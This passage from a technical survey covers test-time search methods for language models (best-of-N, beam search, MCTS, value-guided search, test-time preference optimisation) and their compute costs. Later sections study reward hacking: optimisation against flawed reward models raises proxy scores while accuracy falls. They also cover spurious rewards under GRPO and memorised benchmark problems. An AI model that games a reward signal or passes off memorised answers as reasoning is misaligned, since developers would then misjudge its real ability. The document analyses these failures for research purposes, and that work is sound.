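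Best-of-N becomes wasteful as N grows. If the samples are independent and no scores tie, the $n$th sample is the best so far with probability $1/n$. Eight samples therefore set a new best $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/8 \approx 2.7$ times on average, so about 66% of samples do not improve on the best earlier one. Wang, Cai and colleagues measured 66% to 67% in three models. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists several variants of best-of-N, including one that saves compute by abandoning unpromising responses early, one that replaces scores with a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons, and one that uses the model's own confidence instead of a reward model.

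### Searching step by step

Best-of-N uses as much computation on a solution that goes wrong in its first line as on a sound one. Beam search is meant to avoid this by using a PRM to score unfinished solutions. With a budget of four, the model might write four openings, and the system keeps the two with the highest scores. The model then continues each in two ways, which makes four partial solutions again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. The system chooses among them by best-of-N or a weighted vote.

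Lookahead search lets the model write $k$ further steps before the PRM scores a partial solution, which takes $k+1$ times as much compute. Diverse verifier tree search runs several separate beam searches so that they do not all start with the same steps. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) picks a promising branch, adds steps to it, has the model finish the solution, and passes the final score back along the branch. The value of a step is the average score of the finished solutions that contain it.

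All of these methods need responses that divide into steps and a score that is meaningful for a partial response, so they suit mathematics better than instruction following.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2025) made the best-known early comparison of search methods in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 MATH problems, which they sorted into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one. Beam search did better than a weighted vote over complete sampled solutions on fairly hard problems and with small budgets, but worse on easy problems and with large budgets. No method made real progress on the hardest fifth. By choosing the better method for each level and budget, they came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 16 generations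 instead of 64.

That saving does not include the compute needed to estimate how hard each problem is. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem, many times more than the search itself used, and acknowledge that they left this compute out for simplicity. Their results are good evidence that the best method depends on difficulty, but a real system would save nothing unless it could estimate difficulty with much less compute.

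In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) ran a broader test on 23 datasets, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its corresponding PRM.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 | 71.4% | 82 |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 210 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 894 |
| Pass@8 | 79.8% | 82 |

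Neither beam search nor MCTS differed significantly from best-of-8, although they generated about 2.6 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. One dataset, on which MCTS scored only 31.7%, lowers its average somewhat. Without that dataset, MCTS would lead best-of-8 by 73.0% to 72.6%, which is still a small gain for 11 times as many tokens.

Cinquin and colleagues trace the problem to the PRM's early scores. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps before the end. Their best version of best-of-8 uses only the score of the last step. Beam search has to use the early scores, so it can discard a good solution before more reliable scores are available.

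*Why Deterministic PRM Guidance Underperforms in Discrete Diffusion Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger gap for Dream 7B, a diffusion language model that fills in a response over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. On GSM8K, choosing among 32 finished responses with a reward model raised accuracy from 43.1% to 82.7%, and a weighted vote came within 0.4 points of that. Steering generation with step scores at the same budget gave an accuracy 12.7 points lower than choosing among finished responses.

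Tree search looks more useful for very small models. Gadetsky and colleagues found that diverse verifier tree search beat best-of-N by 2.8% with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters and by 1.5% with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion. It beat majority voting by 6.9% and 4.4%, respectively. The advantage was smaller with larger models, for which voting was already a strong baseline. This is probably because weak models make early mistakes more often, so catching them helps more.

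Tran and colleagues try to fix beam search by making its decisions reversible. Their method keeps every partial solution in a pool, so the search can return to one that it passed over earlier. If the system always continued the highest-scoring partial solutions, it would never go back, because the ones it is currently extending have already outscored the older ones. At each step, the system therefore draws a random subset of the pool and continues the best partial solutions in that subset. When the average PRM score in the pool is low, it draws a smaller subset and so relies less on the ranking. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over MATH-500, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and Minerva Math.

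| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote over 32 | 50.2% | 24,949 |
| Best-of-32 | 52.6% | 24,865 |
| Beam search | 52.1% | 35,254 |
| Pool, always continuing the best | 51.6% | 18,497 |
| Pool, best of a random subset | 54.7% | 16,314 |

The random subset accounts for the whole advantage over best-of-32, since the pool did worse without it. More than half of the two-point lead comes from Minerva Math (43.3% against 38.5%), and the new method was slightly behind on AIME.

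### Searching in longer blocks

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, often without clear steps for a PRM to score. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces the PRM with a value model, which can estimate after any token how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. The search works like beam search, but it extends partial solutions in blocks of 4,096 tokens. It generates two candidate continuations for each partial solution and chooses the final answer by a weighted vote.

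They used a value model with 1.5 billion parameters to guide a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, 120 problems in all. A single response was right 19.4% of the time, a majority vote over 256 responses reached 39.7%, a weighted vote 43.2%, and value-guided search 45.7%. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for the last figure as 64 generations, but its results table and main text give 256.)

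Plain voting accounted for 20.3 points of the 26.3-point gain, the value model's scores added 3.5, and steering the search added 2.5. The gain from steering is not much larger than the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about one point. But accuracy fell when Wang, Zhou and colleagues chose the blocks at random and kept the rest of the method, so steering does seem to help. The final vote also matters, because search did not bring the same benefit when they used best-of-N to select the answer instead.

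The search's advantage over majority voting shrank as the guided model grew, from 5.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model with 128 generations to 1.4 points for a 14-billion-parameter model with 64. On AIME 2025, the larger model scored higher with majority voting (67.0%) than with the search (59.6%). The value model was trained on solutions completed by the smallest model, so its estimates may not fit the longer reasoning of a stronger one.

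Value-guided search needs many training problems with checkable answers, and its final vote needs some of the answers to match. Wang, Zhou and colleagues suggest the method could work for any task with an automatic reward, but they tested it only on competition mathematics.

### Revising with feedback from a reward

Revision does not depend on several responses giving the same answer, so it can suit both mathematics and instruction following, but the model must be able to improve its own work. Snell and colleagues considered prompting alone ineffective for this in mathematics, so they trained PaLM 2-S* to correct wrong solutions. Revising in sequence then beat sampling independently with the same number of attempts. However, the model had seen only wrong attempts to revise in training, and it turned about 38% of correct answers into wrong ones. The system therefore has to choose among all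 the versions rather than return the last.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, use an ordinary chat model and a reward model, without training either. Their method, TPO, proceeds as follows:

1. The model writes five responses, and the reward model scores them.
2. The model compares the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and explains why the first is better.
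3. The model turns this explanation into instructions for improvement and writes five new responses that follow them.
4. The reward model scores the new responses, and the system repeats the comparison with the best and worst responses so far.
5. After two rounds of revision, the system returns the highest-scoring response of all 15.

One example prompt asks for good universities for studying robotics. The lowest-scoring response discussed only MIT. The language model's critique listed this as a weakness, and listed as a strength that the best response covered five universities with details. The reward model gives only scores, so the critique is a guess at the reasons for them.

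| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 70B before preference training | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| The same with TPO | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| The same with TPO | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |

The Tülu model's raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose by 23.7 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 5.2. Much of the apparent improvement in chat therefore seems to come from longer answers. The gain on MATH-500 does not have this weakness, because a wrong final answer is marked wrong however long the response is.

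Li, Hu and colleagues also compared TPO with best-of-N on a sample of chat prompts. A GPT-4 judge preferred TPO to best-of-30 in 65.2% of comparisons and to best-of-60 in 57.5%, although TPO generated only 15 responses. The researchers describe no correction for response length in this test, and they did not run it on MATH-500. Wang, Cai and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using only two responses per round of TPO. TPO scored 77.6% and best-of-8 scored 77.8%.

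TPO also needs a model that can write a useful critique and follow it. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the reward fell from one round to the next. For instruction following, *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) applies both revision and best-of-N to finished responses, with up to ten instructions per request.

Wang, Cai and colleagues' method, ∇-Reasoner, revises one token at a time. It uses the gradients of the reward and of the text's likelihood to choose a replacement token, has the model complete the response from there, and keeps the change only if the reward increases. Only 29% to 40% of the proposed changes failed to increase the reward, whereas 66% of unguided samples failed to set a new best. The method scored 80.4% on MATH-500, 2.6 points above best-of-8, which amounts to 13 more problems solved. It requires a reward model that shares the base model's vocabulary, and researchers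 have tested it only on mathematics.

### What a fair comparison must equalise

Two search methods should use the same base model and the same total compute, and that total has to include the reward model. A model with $P$ parameters performs roughly $2P$ arithmetic operations for each token that it reads or writes. If the base model has $P_b$ parameters and the reward model $P_r$, best-of-N with responses of $T$ tokens costs about

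$$2NT\,(P_b + P_r)$$

A majority vote requires only $2NTP_b$ of compute. When both models have 7 billion parameters, best-of-32 should therefore be compared with a vote over 64 responses. Tran and colleagues count only generated tokens, which makes every method that uses a PRM look more efficient than it is relative to voting. This matters less when both methods being compared use a PRM, and Tran and colleagues also found an advantage in running time on MATH-500.

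Snell and colleagues count the reward model as doubling the compute a search uses. Wang, Zhou and colleagues estimate that their value model uses far below 1% of the compute needed for generation, because they need its score only at the end of each block. That seems too low as a count of operations, since the value model must still read the whole block to score its end. It is more reasonable as an estimate of running time, because a model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time. Doubling the budget of the majority vote would probably not close the gap in their experiment, since adding responses beyond 256 changes few results.

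A PRM that rereads the whole solution after every step takes even more computation. *KV-PRM* (2026) proposes a PRM that reuses the base model's stored calculations for the text so far. This cut the arithmetic for each score by a factor of about 900 to 4,900, depending on the length of the text, and made scoring 15 to 37 times faster.

Judges that write out their reasoning can use more compute than the responses they judge. If a judge of the same size writes 1,000 tokens to check a 500-token solution, eight checked solutions take about as much compute as 24 unchecked ones, so best-of-8 should be compared with a vote over 24. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between writing solutions and checking each one several times, and found that as the budget grows, the number of solutions should increase 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks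 per solution.

Which search method looks more efficient can depend on how computation is counted. Wang, Cai and colleagues report that ∇-Reasoner needs up to 40.2% fewer "model calls" than best-of-8. One call can mean generating a single token or processing a complete response in parallel, and for a response of 1,000 tokens the second takes about a thousand times as much arithmetic. They justify counting both as one call by arguing that they can take a similar time on ideal hardware. That may suit a user waiting for one answer, but a company that serves millions of requests also has to pay for the arithmetic.

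Whether search or training takes less compute depends on how often people will use the model. Li, Hu and colleagues estimate that TPO needs 9.3 petaFLOPs (9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations) per request, while preference training for the same 70-billion-parameter model takes 72,840 petaFLOPs once. TPO therefore takes less compute in total until the model has handled about 7,800 requests.

The same reasoning applies to a larger model. Snell and colleagues asked how much search a small model could afford if it had the same total budget, for training and use together, as a model $M$ times its size. If $D_{\mathrm{pre}}$ is the number of training tokens and $D_{\mathrm{inf}}$ the number of tokens the model will generate in use, the small model can multiply its compute per request by

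$$M + \frac{3}{2}\,\frac{D_{\mathrm{pre}}}{D_{\mathrm{inf}}}\,(M-1)$$

One study compared PaLM 2-S* with a model about 14 times as large, given the same total compute for training and use. If the models generate only 8% as many tokens in use as they were trained on, the small model can use 258 times its usual compute on each request. If they generate 11 times as many, the factor drops to 16. Search with the small model tended to do better on easy and moderately hard problems when use was light, while the larger model tended to do better on the hardest problems and under heavy use.

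## When more search gives worse answers

Suppose a base model solves a mathematics problem on 30% of its attempts, and a reward model gives these correct responses a score of 0.9. Another 69% of the responses are plainly wrong and score 0. The last 1% are also wrong, but the reward model misjudges them and gives them a score of 1. Best-of-N then returns a correct response only if the N samples include at least one correct response and no misjudged one. The samples contain no misjudged response with probability $0.99^N$, and they are all plainly wrong with probability $0.69^N$, so the chance of a correct answer is

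$$0.99^N - 0.69^N$$

| N | Average score of the chosen response | Correct with this reward model | Correct with a perfect checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 30% | 30% |
| 4 | 0.70 | 73% | 76% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 88% | 97% |
| 64 | 0.95 | 53% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 0.99 | 8% | over 99.9% |

Best-of-N accuracy peaks at ten samples. By then the samples almost always include a correct response, and further samples mostly add chances of drawing a wrong one that scores too highly. From 120 samples on, best-of-N is less accurate than a single response.

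This reward model is excellent by ordinary standards, since it scores a correct response higher than a wrong one 69 times out of 70. If the misjudged responses are ten times rarer, accuracy peaks higher, at 98% with about 16 samples, but still drops below 50% after about 700.

### How far selection moves the output

Best-of-N shifts the distribution of the responses that users receive. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's responses that score lower than a given response. If no scores tie, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for a single sample, and has density $Nu^{N-1}$ for the best of N. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore

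$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\left(Nu^{N-1}\right)du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Ties make the divergence smaller, so this is the most that best-of-N can move the output. The limit is 1.4 for 10 samples and 4.5 for 256. It is the same for every reward, so it doesn't show whether the responses get better. In the example, a perfect checker can move the output by at most $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.2, because it only removes the wrong responses. With the flawed reward model, the divergence approaches $\log 100$, or 4.6, as the output narrows to the misjudged 1%.

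The standard measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a "gold-standard" reward model stand in for human judges, trained proxy reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the proxies. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

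Here $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement and $\beta$ is how quickly over-optimisation cancels it. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If it peaked at 10 samples, it would return to its starting level at about 740. The invented example returns to its starting level at 120 samples because all of its errors have the top score.

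Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold reward. With reinforcement learning, both improvement and over-optimisation occurred at a larger KL divergence than with best-of-N. Larger base models gained less from the optimisation but over-optimised about as much.

Two later papers extend these fits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second curve also describes methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) varies the number of preference comparisons $M$ used to train the proxy from 600 to 300,000, and fits the peak gain in gold reward by $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$. This 500-fold increase in $M$ raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, so the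 peak rises slowly as more preferences are collected.

### The loss that no selection method can avoid

Huang and colleagues, whose coverage measure $C$ appeared earlier, asked how much of this loss a better selection method could prevent. They define regret as the average true reward of a good comparison policy $\pi^*$ minus that of the method under test, $\hat\pi$. The quality of the reward model is $\varepsilon^2$, its squared error averaged over the base model's responses. For every selection method and every value of $C$ from 16 up to the largest that the base model allows, Huang and colleagues prove that some problem exists on which

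$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \ge \tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $J$ is the average true reward. In words, no amount of sampling can guarantee to make up for an inaccurate reward model, and the possible loss is larger when the base model rarely produces good responses. If $C$ is 16 and $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.01, with rewards between 0 and 1, every method will fall at least 0.1 short on some problem. This is a worst case. A reward model with the same average error does no harm if it underrates bad responses.

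For best-of-N, the number of samples has two opposite effects. No response can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base model, so the squared error averaged over chosen responses is at most $N\varepsilon^2$. More samples also make it less likely that the search misses the good responses. For rewards between 0 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

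The first term falls with N and the second rises. At the best N, the bound shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the lower bound for all methods shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.001, these factors are 0.01 and 0.001. Huang and colleagues also prove that on some problems no choice of N improves on the $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ rate. The best N may also differ between prompts, and finding it requires the true reward.

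### A more cautious way to choose

InferenceTimePessimism, the method that Huang and colleagues propose, separates the number of samples from the degree of caution, which a parameter $\beta$ controls. It works as follows:

1. The system samples N responses and scores them.
2. It finds the threshold $\lambda$ at which the average of $\max\{(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta,\,0\}$ over the samples is 1, where $\hat r$ is a response's score.
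3. It gives each response the weight $w = \max\{(\hat r - \lambda)/\beta,\,0\}$, so a response below the threshold gets zero.
4. It goes through the responses one at a time and accepts each with probability $w/M$, where $M$ is the weight of a response with the highest possible score. It returns the first one that it accepts.
5. If it accepts none, it returns a fresh sample from the base model. (In the experiments it fell back on best-of-N instead.)

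In the example, a $\beta$ of 0.125 puts the threshold at 0.5. Correct responses get a weight of 3.2 and misjudged ones get 4, which is also $M$. The system therefore accepts 80% of the correct responses, all of the misjudged ones and none of the rest. Of the responses it accepts, 96% are correct. With few samples it often accepts none and has to return a fresh one, but its accuracy rises to 96% as N grows and stays there, while best-of-N peaks at 88%.

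The method avoids responses that the reward model has misjudged, even though it can't identify them, because it gives only slightly more weight to a score of 1 than to a score of 0.9. The misjudged responses therefore stay almost as rare, relative to correct ones, as they were in the base model. But when $\beta$ is 0.001 or below, the threshold reaches 0.9 and the system accepts only misjudged responses.

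These weights maximise the average score minus $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$ divergence from the base model, which is half the average of $(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)^2$. A KL penalty would give the exponential weights derived earlier, which let a few extreme scores dominate. With the right $\beta$, the regret of InferenceTimePessimism matches the lower bound up to a constant, and for any fixed $\beta$ the guarantee still holds as N grows.

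The practical results are less favourable. The table shows how much each method, with a budget of 8,192 samples, changed Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single response.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, cautious | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (1.4B) | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma (2B) | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama (3B) | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
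| ArmoRM (8B) | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

The cautious method clearly helped with the weakest reward model but clearly hurt on GSM8K with the largest. The other differences are within the margins of error, which are about 2 points on GSM8K and 7 to 12 on MATH. The comparison favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best $\beta$ for it but kept best-of-N at 8,192 samples. They found that best-of-N performed about as well when N was well chosen, and they suspect the right-or-wrong marking is the reason.

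They also plotted the scores of a small Gemma model's responses to one GSM8K problem. When ArmoRM scored them, no wrong response outscored the best correct one, compared with the misjudged 1% in the earlier example. A large enough sample would therefore always lead to a correct answer, and caution could only make the results worse.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) attributes the decline to responses unlike those the reward model learned from. On GSM8K, its cautious method kept improving with more samples, while ordinary best-of-N improved and then got worse. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) measure performance by win rate instead of average true reward. They prove that earlier approaches are suboptimal by this measure and that best-of-N can still be hacked, and they propose a variant of best-of-N that can't be. Which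 method is optimal therefore depends on whether the aim is high average quality or frequent wins.

### Adjusting caution to each prompt

Since caution helps with some reward models and hurts with others, *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) tries to set the level of caution for each prompt, based on how the highest scores are distributed. With scores between 0 and 1, it assumes that the share of responses within a distance $u$ of the maximum is about $u^{1/\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is 4, about 32% of responses score above 0.99. If it is 0.5, only one in 10,000 does. Hsu and colleagues call the first case a heavy tail and argue that it requires caution, because many responses score near the maximum, where the reward model's errors matter most. In a light tail, high scores are rare and the search should pursue them.

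The system estimates $\kappa$ from the K highest of its N scores, where $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$th highest:

$$\hat\kappa = \frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}}$$

If K is 2 and the top three scores are 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, the estimate is 1.15. If they are 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60, it is 0.04. The system converts the estimate into a number $\alpha$ between 1 and 2 and draws one of the N responses with probability proportional to $w$:

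$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}, \qquad w = \left[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{\hat r}{\lambda}\right]^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is a fixed setting, unlike the threshold above, and $\kappa_0$ is the median estimate over all prompts. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the weight approaches $e^{\hat r/\lambda}$, a softened version of best-of-N. When $\alpha = 2$, the weight is linear in the score, as in InferenceTimePessimism.

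The transition between the two is very uneven. With $\lambda = 0.01$, which Hsu and colleagues use in one of their tests, a response that scores 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one that scores 0.9 when $\alpha$ is near 1. It is 1.23 times as likely at $\alpha = 1.5$, the value for the median prompt, and 1.11 times as likely at $\alpha = 2$. Most prompts therefore get nearly full caution.

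Hsu and colleagues tested three small models with four reward models on GSM8K and MATH, using up to 1,024 samples. In their plots, best-of-N's reward score often rose while its accuracy fell, and the linear rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails avoided the decline and was usually more accurate than the linear rule. It beat every alternative on MATH with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model, but only matched the cautious rule on GSM8K with the small Gemma model and the same reward model. The paper shows these results as curves, with no table of accuracies, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. Its formula for InferenceTimePessimism also omits the threshold that removes low-scoring responses. If the experiments omitted it too, they compared Best-of-Tails with a weaker version of that method.

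A more basic difficulty is that the estimate uses only the proxy's scores, which could be the same whether the reward model is right or wrong about the responses it scores highest. If the top 1% in the worked example were the best solutions instead of misjudged ones, $\hat\kappa$ would not change. The scores in that example also fall into separate clusters. Hsu and colleagues list this among the conditions that can make their estimate misleading, along with samples of fewer than 50 responses.

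### When a search discards every good path

More search can also make answers worse in beam search, which may discard a good solution before it is finished. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They guided the search with either a process reward model or a value model trained on final answers.

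On GSM8K, search with the process reward model led by more than 20 points when each method produced one complete solution. It was behind with 16 solutions, and by about 5 points with 32. The next table shows beam search's lead on MATH with DeepSeekMath, in percentage points. For the last column, Yu and colleagues trained the models only on levels 1 to 4.

| Guide | Solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 5, not trained on |
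|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 | +1.2 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 | −32.8 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 | +5.0 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 | −39.1 |

These figures measure coverage, as pass@k does. They don't show that beam search would return a worse single answer, since someone still has to choose among the 32 independent solutions. Where a program can check each solution, as with formal proofs, coverage equals accuracy. The comparison favoured beam search in one respect, because beam search generated eight candidates at each step for every path it kept.

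Independent samples have an advantage because they fail separately. The paths in a beam search often share their first steps, so if the search keeps only bad first steps, all 32 paths can fail. Yu and colleagues checked for this by having the model complete partial solutions up to 16 times. They attribute 77% to 89% of the value-guided search's failures to steps at which it discarded every partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

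Giving the search more candidates at each step did not help and sometimes lowered coverage. Choosing among them partly at random helped, raising the share of steps at which the search kept a promising path by up to 11.8 percentage points on level 4 MATH problems when training included no problems of that level. Yu and colleagues measured this only at individual steps, though Tran and colleagues' random subsets, described earlier, improved the final answers of a similar search. The process reward model's poor results may be partly due to missing labels in its training data, and a larger model might make fewer mistakes.

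### Accuracy beside the proxy

In best-of-N, the average proxy reward never falls as the number of samples grows, because the best score among 20 responses is at least as high as the best among the first 10. It would rise even if the reward model assigned scores at random, so a rising reward curve is not evidence that the answers are getting better. In the table at the start of this section, the average score rises from 0.89 to 0.99 while accuracy falls from 88% to 8%.

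The decline is visible in mathematics because accuracy can be measured against an answer key, separately from the reward. For their test on chat prompts, which have no answer key, Hsu and colleagues used another reward model as the true reward, and the two reward models could share a bias. On IFEval, a search that uses the benchmark's own checkers as its reward can't show a decline, because the reward and the test score are the same.

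Some studies use mathematics problems but don't report the accuracy curve. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) have the model write several 100-token openings and complete each one several times. They fit a normal distribution to the top scores from each opening, predict the best score that more samples would achieve, and spend the remaining budget on the most promising opening. They tested this on AMC and AIME problems, whose answers are easy to check, but measured success by adding up the highest reward for each problem. On AIME 2024, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model reached a total of 120.2 with 1,000 samples per problem, compared with 92.9 for best-of-N.

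This shows that the method finds higher scores for the same budget, as the paper's theory predicts, but not that the model solved more problems. Li, Qian and Mou repeated the test with a second reward model, but again used the same model to guide the search and to score the results. If a reward model has errors like those in the example, a more efficient search reaches the decline in accuracy sooner. In that example, a method that got the effect of 64 samples from only 10 would lower accuracy from 88% to 53%. The paper leaves reward model errors to future work.

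Known answers also let researchers test when a search should stop. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) predicts how accuracy changes with the number of samples and proposes stopping early. Stopping early saved computation and limited the damage on datasets where reward hacking occurred. It did not improve accuracy on datasets where accuracy kept rising with more samples. To know which case applies to a new task, a developer needs some problems from that task with known answers.

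## What a higher benchmark score shows

An answer key shows whether accuracy rose, but not why. Papers on reinforcement learning often conclude from a rise in MATH-500 accuracy that the reward taught the model to reason better. The same rise could appear if the reward's content made no difference, or if the model had already seen the test problems. The starting score may have been too low, or the final one high by chance. Training may also have only made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

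### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. According to the revised version of February 2026, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the correct answer. The first version, from June 2025, gives the starting score as 49.4%. It also reports that rewarding only responses that matched a chosen wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points, and that rewarding any response with something in the answer box raised it by 13.8.

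Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math but usually did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for something that Qwen2.5-Math did before training. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without code. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each type of response had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points to the model's score, roughly half of its gain.

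A reward that is independent of the response shouldn't favour code, or anything else. Shao and colleagues blame a detail of GRPO called clipping. GRPO makes several updates from one batch of responses and limits how far they can move each token's probability. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the response, and let $A$ be the response's advantage. The quantity that GRPO increases is

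$$\min\{\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\}$$

where the clip function cuts $\rho$ off at the two limits and $\varepsilon$ is typically 0.2. When the advantage is positive, the push on a token stops once $\rho$ passes $1+\varepsilon$. When it is negative, the push stops once $\rho$ falls below $1-\varepsilon$. With coin-toss rewards both signs are equally likely, so the average push is proportional to

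$$g(\rho) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon \\ -1 & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

A token that started at a probability of 0.5 is pulled back if it drifts below 0.4 or above 0.6. A token that started at 0.9 would be pulled down only above 1.08, which is impossible for a probability, so the only systematic pull on it is upwards. On this account, random rewards strengthen a model's existing tendencies, and Qwen2.5-Math happens to have a useful one.

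Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, doubt that clipping can have so large an effect. In their runs with the same model, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because under random rewards the larger part has a random sign and tends to cancel out, while a small bias in one direction adds up over hundreds of steps. Their training runs are better evidence, because accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Shao and colleagues saw no such rise in 650 steps without clipping, although accuracy in their repeats with other random seeds rose or fell by chance.

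Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that, with random rewards, accuracy stayed flat under two simpler methods, RLOO and REBEL, but could rise or fall substantially under PPO and GRPO. This suggests that the algorithm causes these changes, even if clipping turns out not to be the part responsible.

Chen and colleagues' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. Suppose $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct. Before scaling, an accurate reward gives the correct responses a total advantage of

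$$n_c\left(1-\frac{n_c}{G}\right) = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

and the expected loss from random rewards comes to exactly the same amount. With 12 correct responses out of 16, for example, both are 3. Nothing is left on average, however strong the model. The calculation may explain why strong models fluctuate less during training, but it is hard to see how it explains an improvement.

The mechanism is unsettled, but none of the proposed explanations depends on the reward's content. If a new reward is tested only on Qwen2.5-Math, a random reward might have produced the same improvement. With correct rewards, the use of code first rose and then fell while the accuracy of ordinary written reasoning improved, so the runs with correct and random rewards probably reached their scores in different ways. A correct reward may therefore add more than the remaining 7.7 points.

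### Problems the model has seen before

Training can also strengthen a model's tendency to reproduce memorised solutions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for memorisation by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and asking them to continue it. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the problem word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
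|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two sets of problems were released after the Qwen models. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the problems from truncated text that often left out the question, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Qwen's training data almost certainly included many of the MATH-500 problems.

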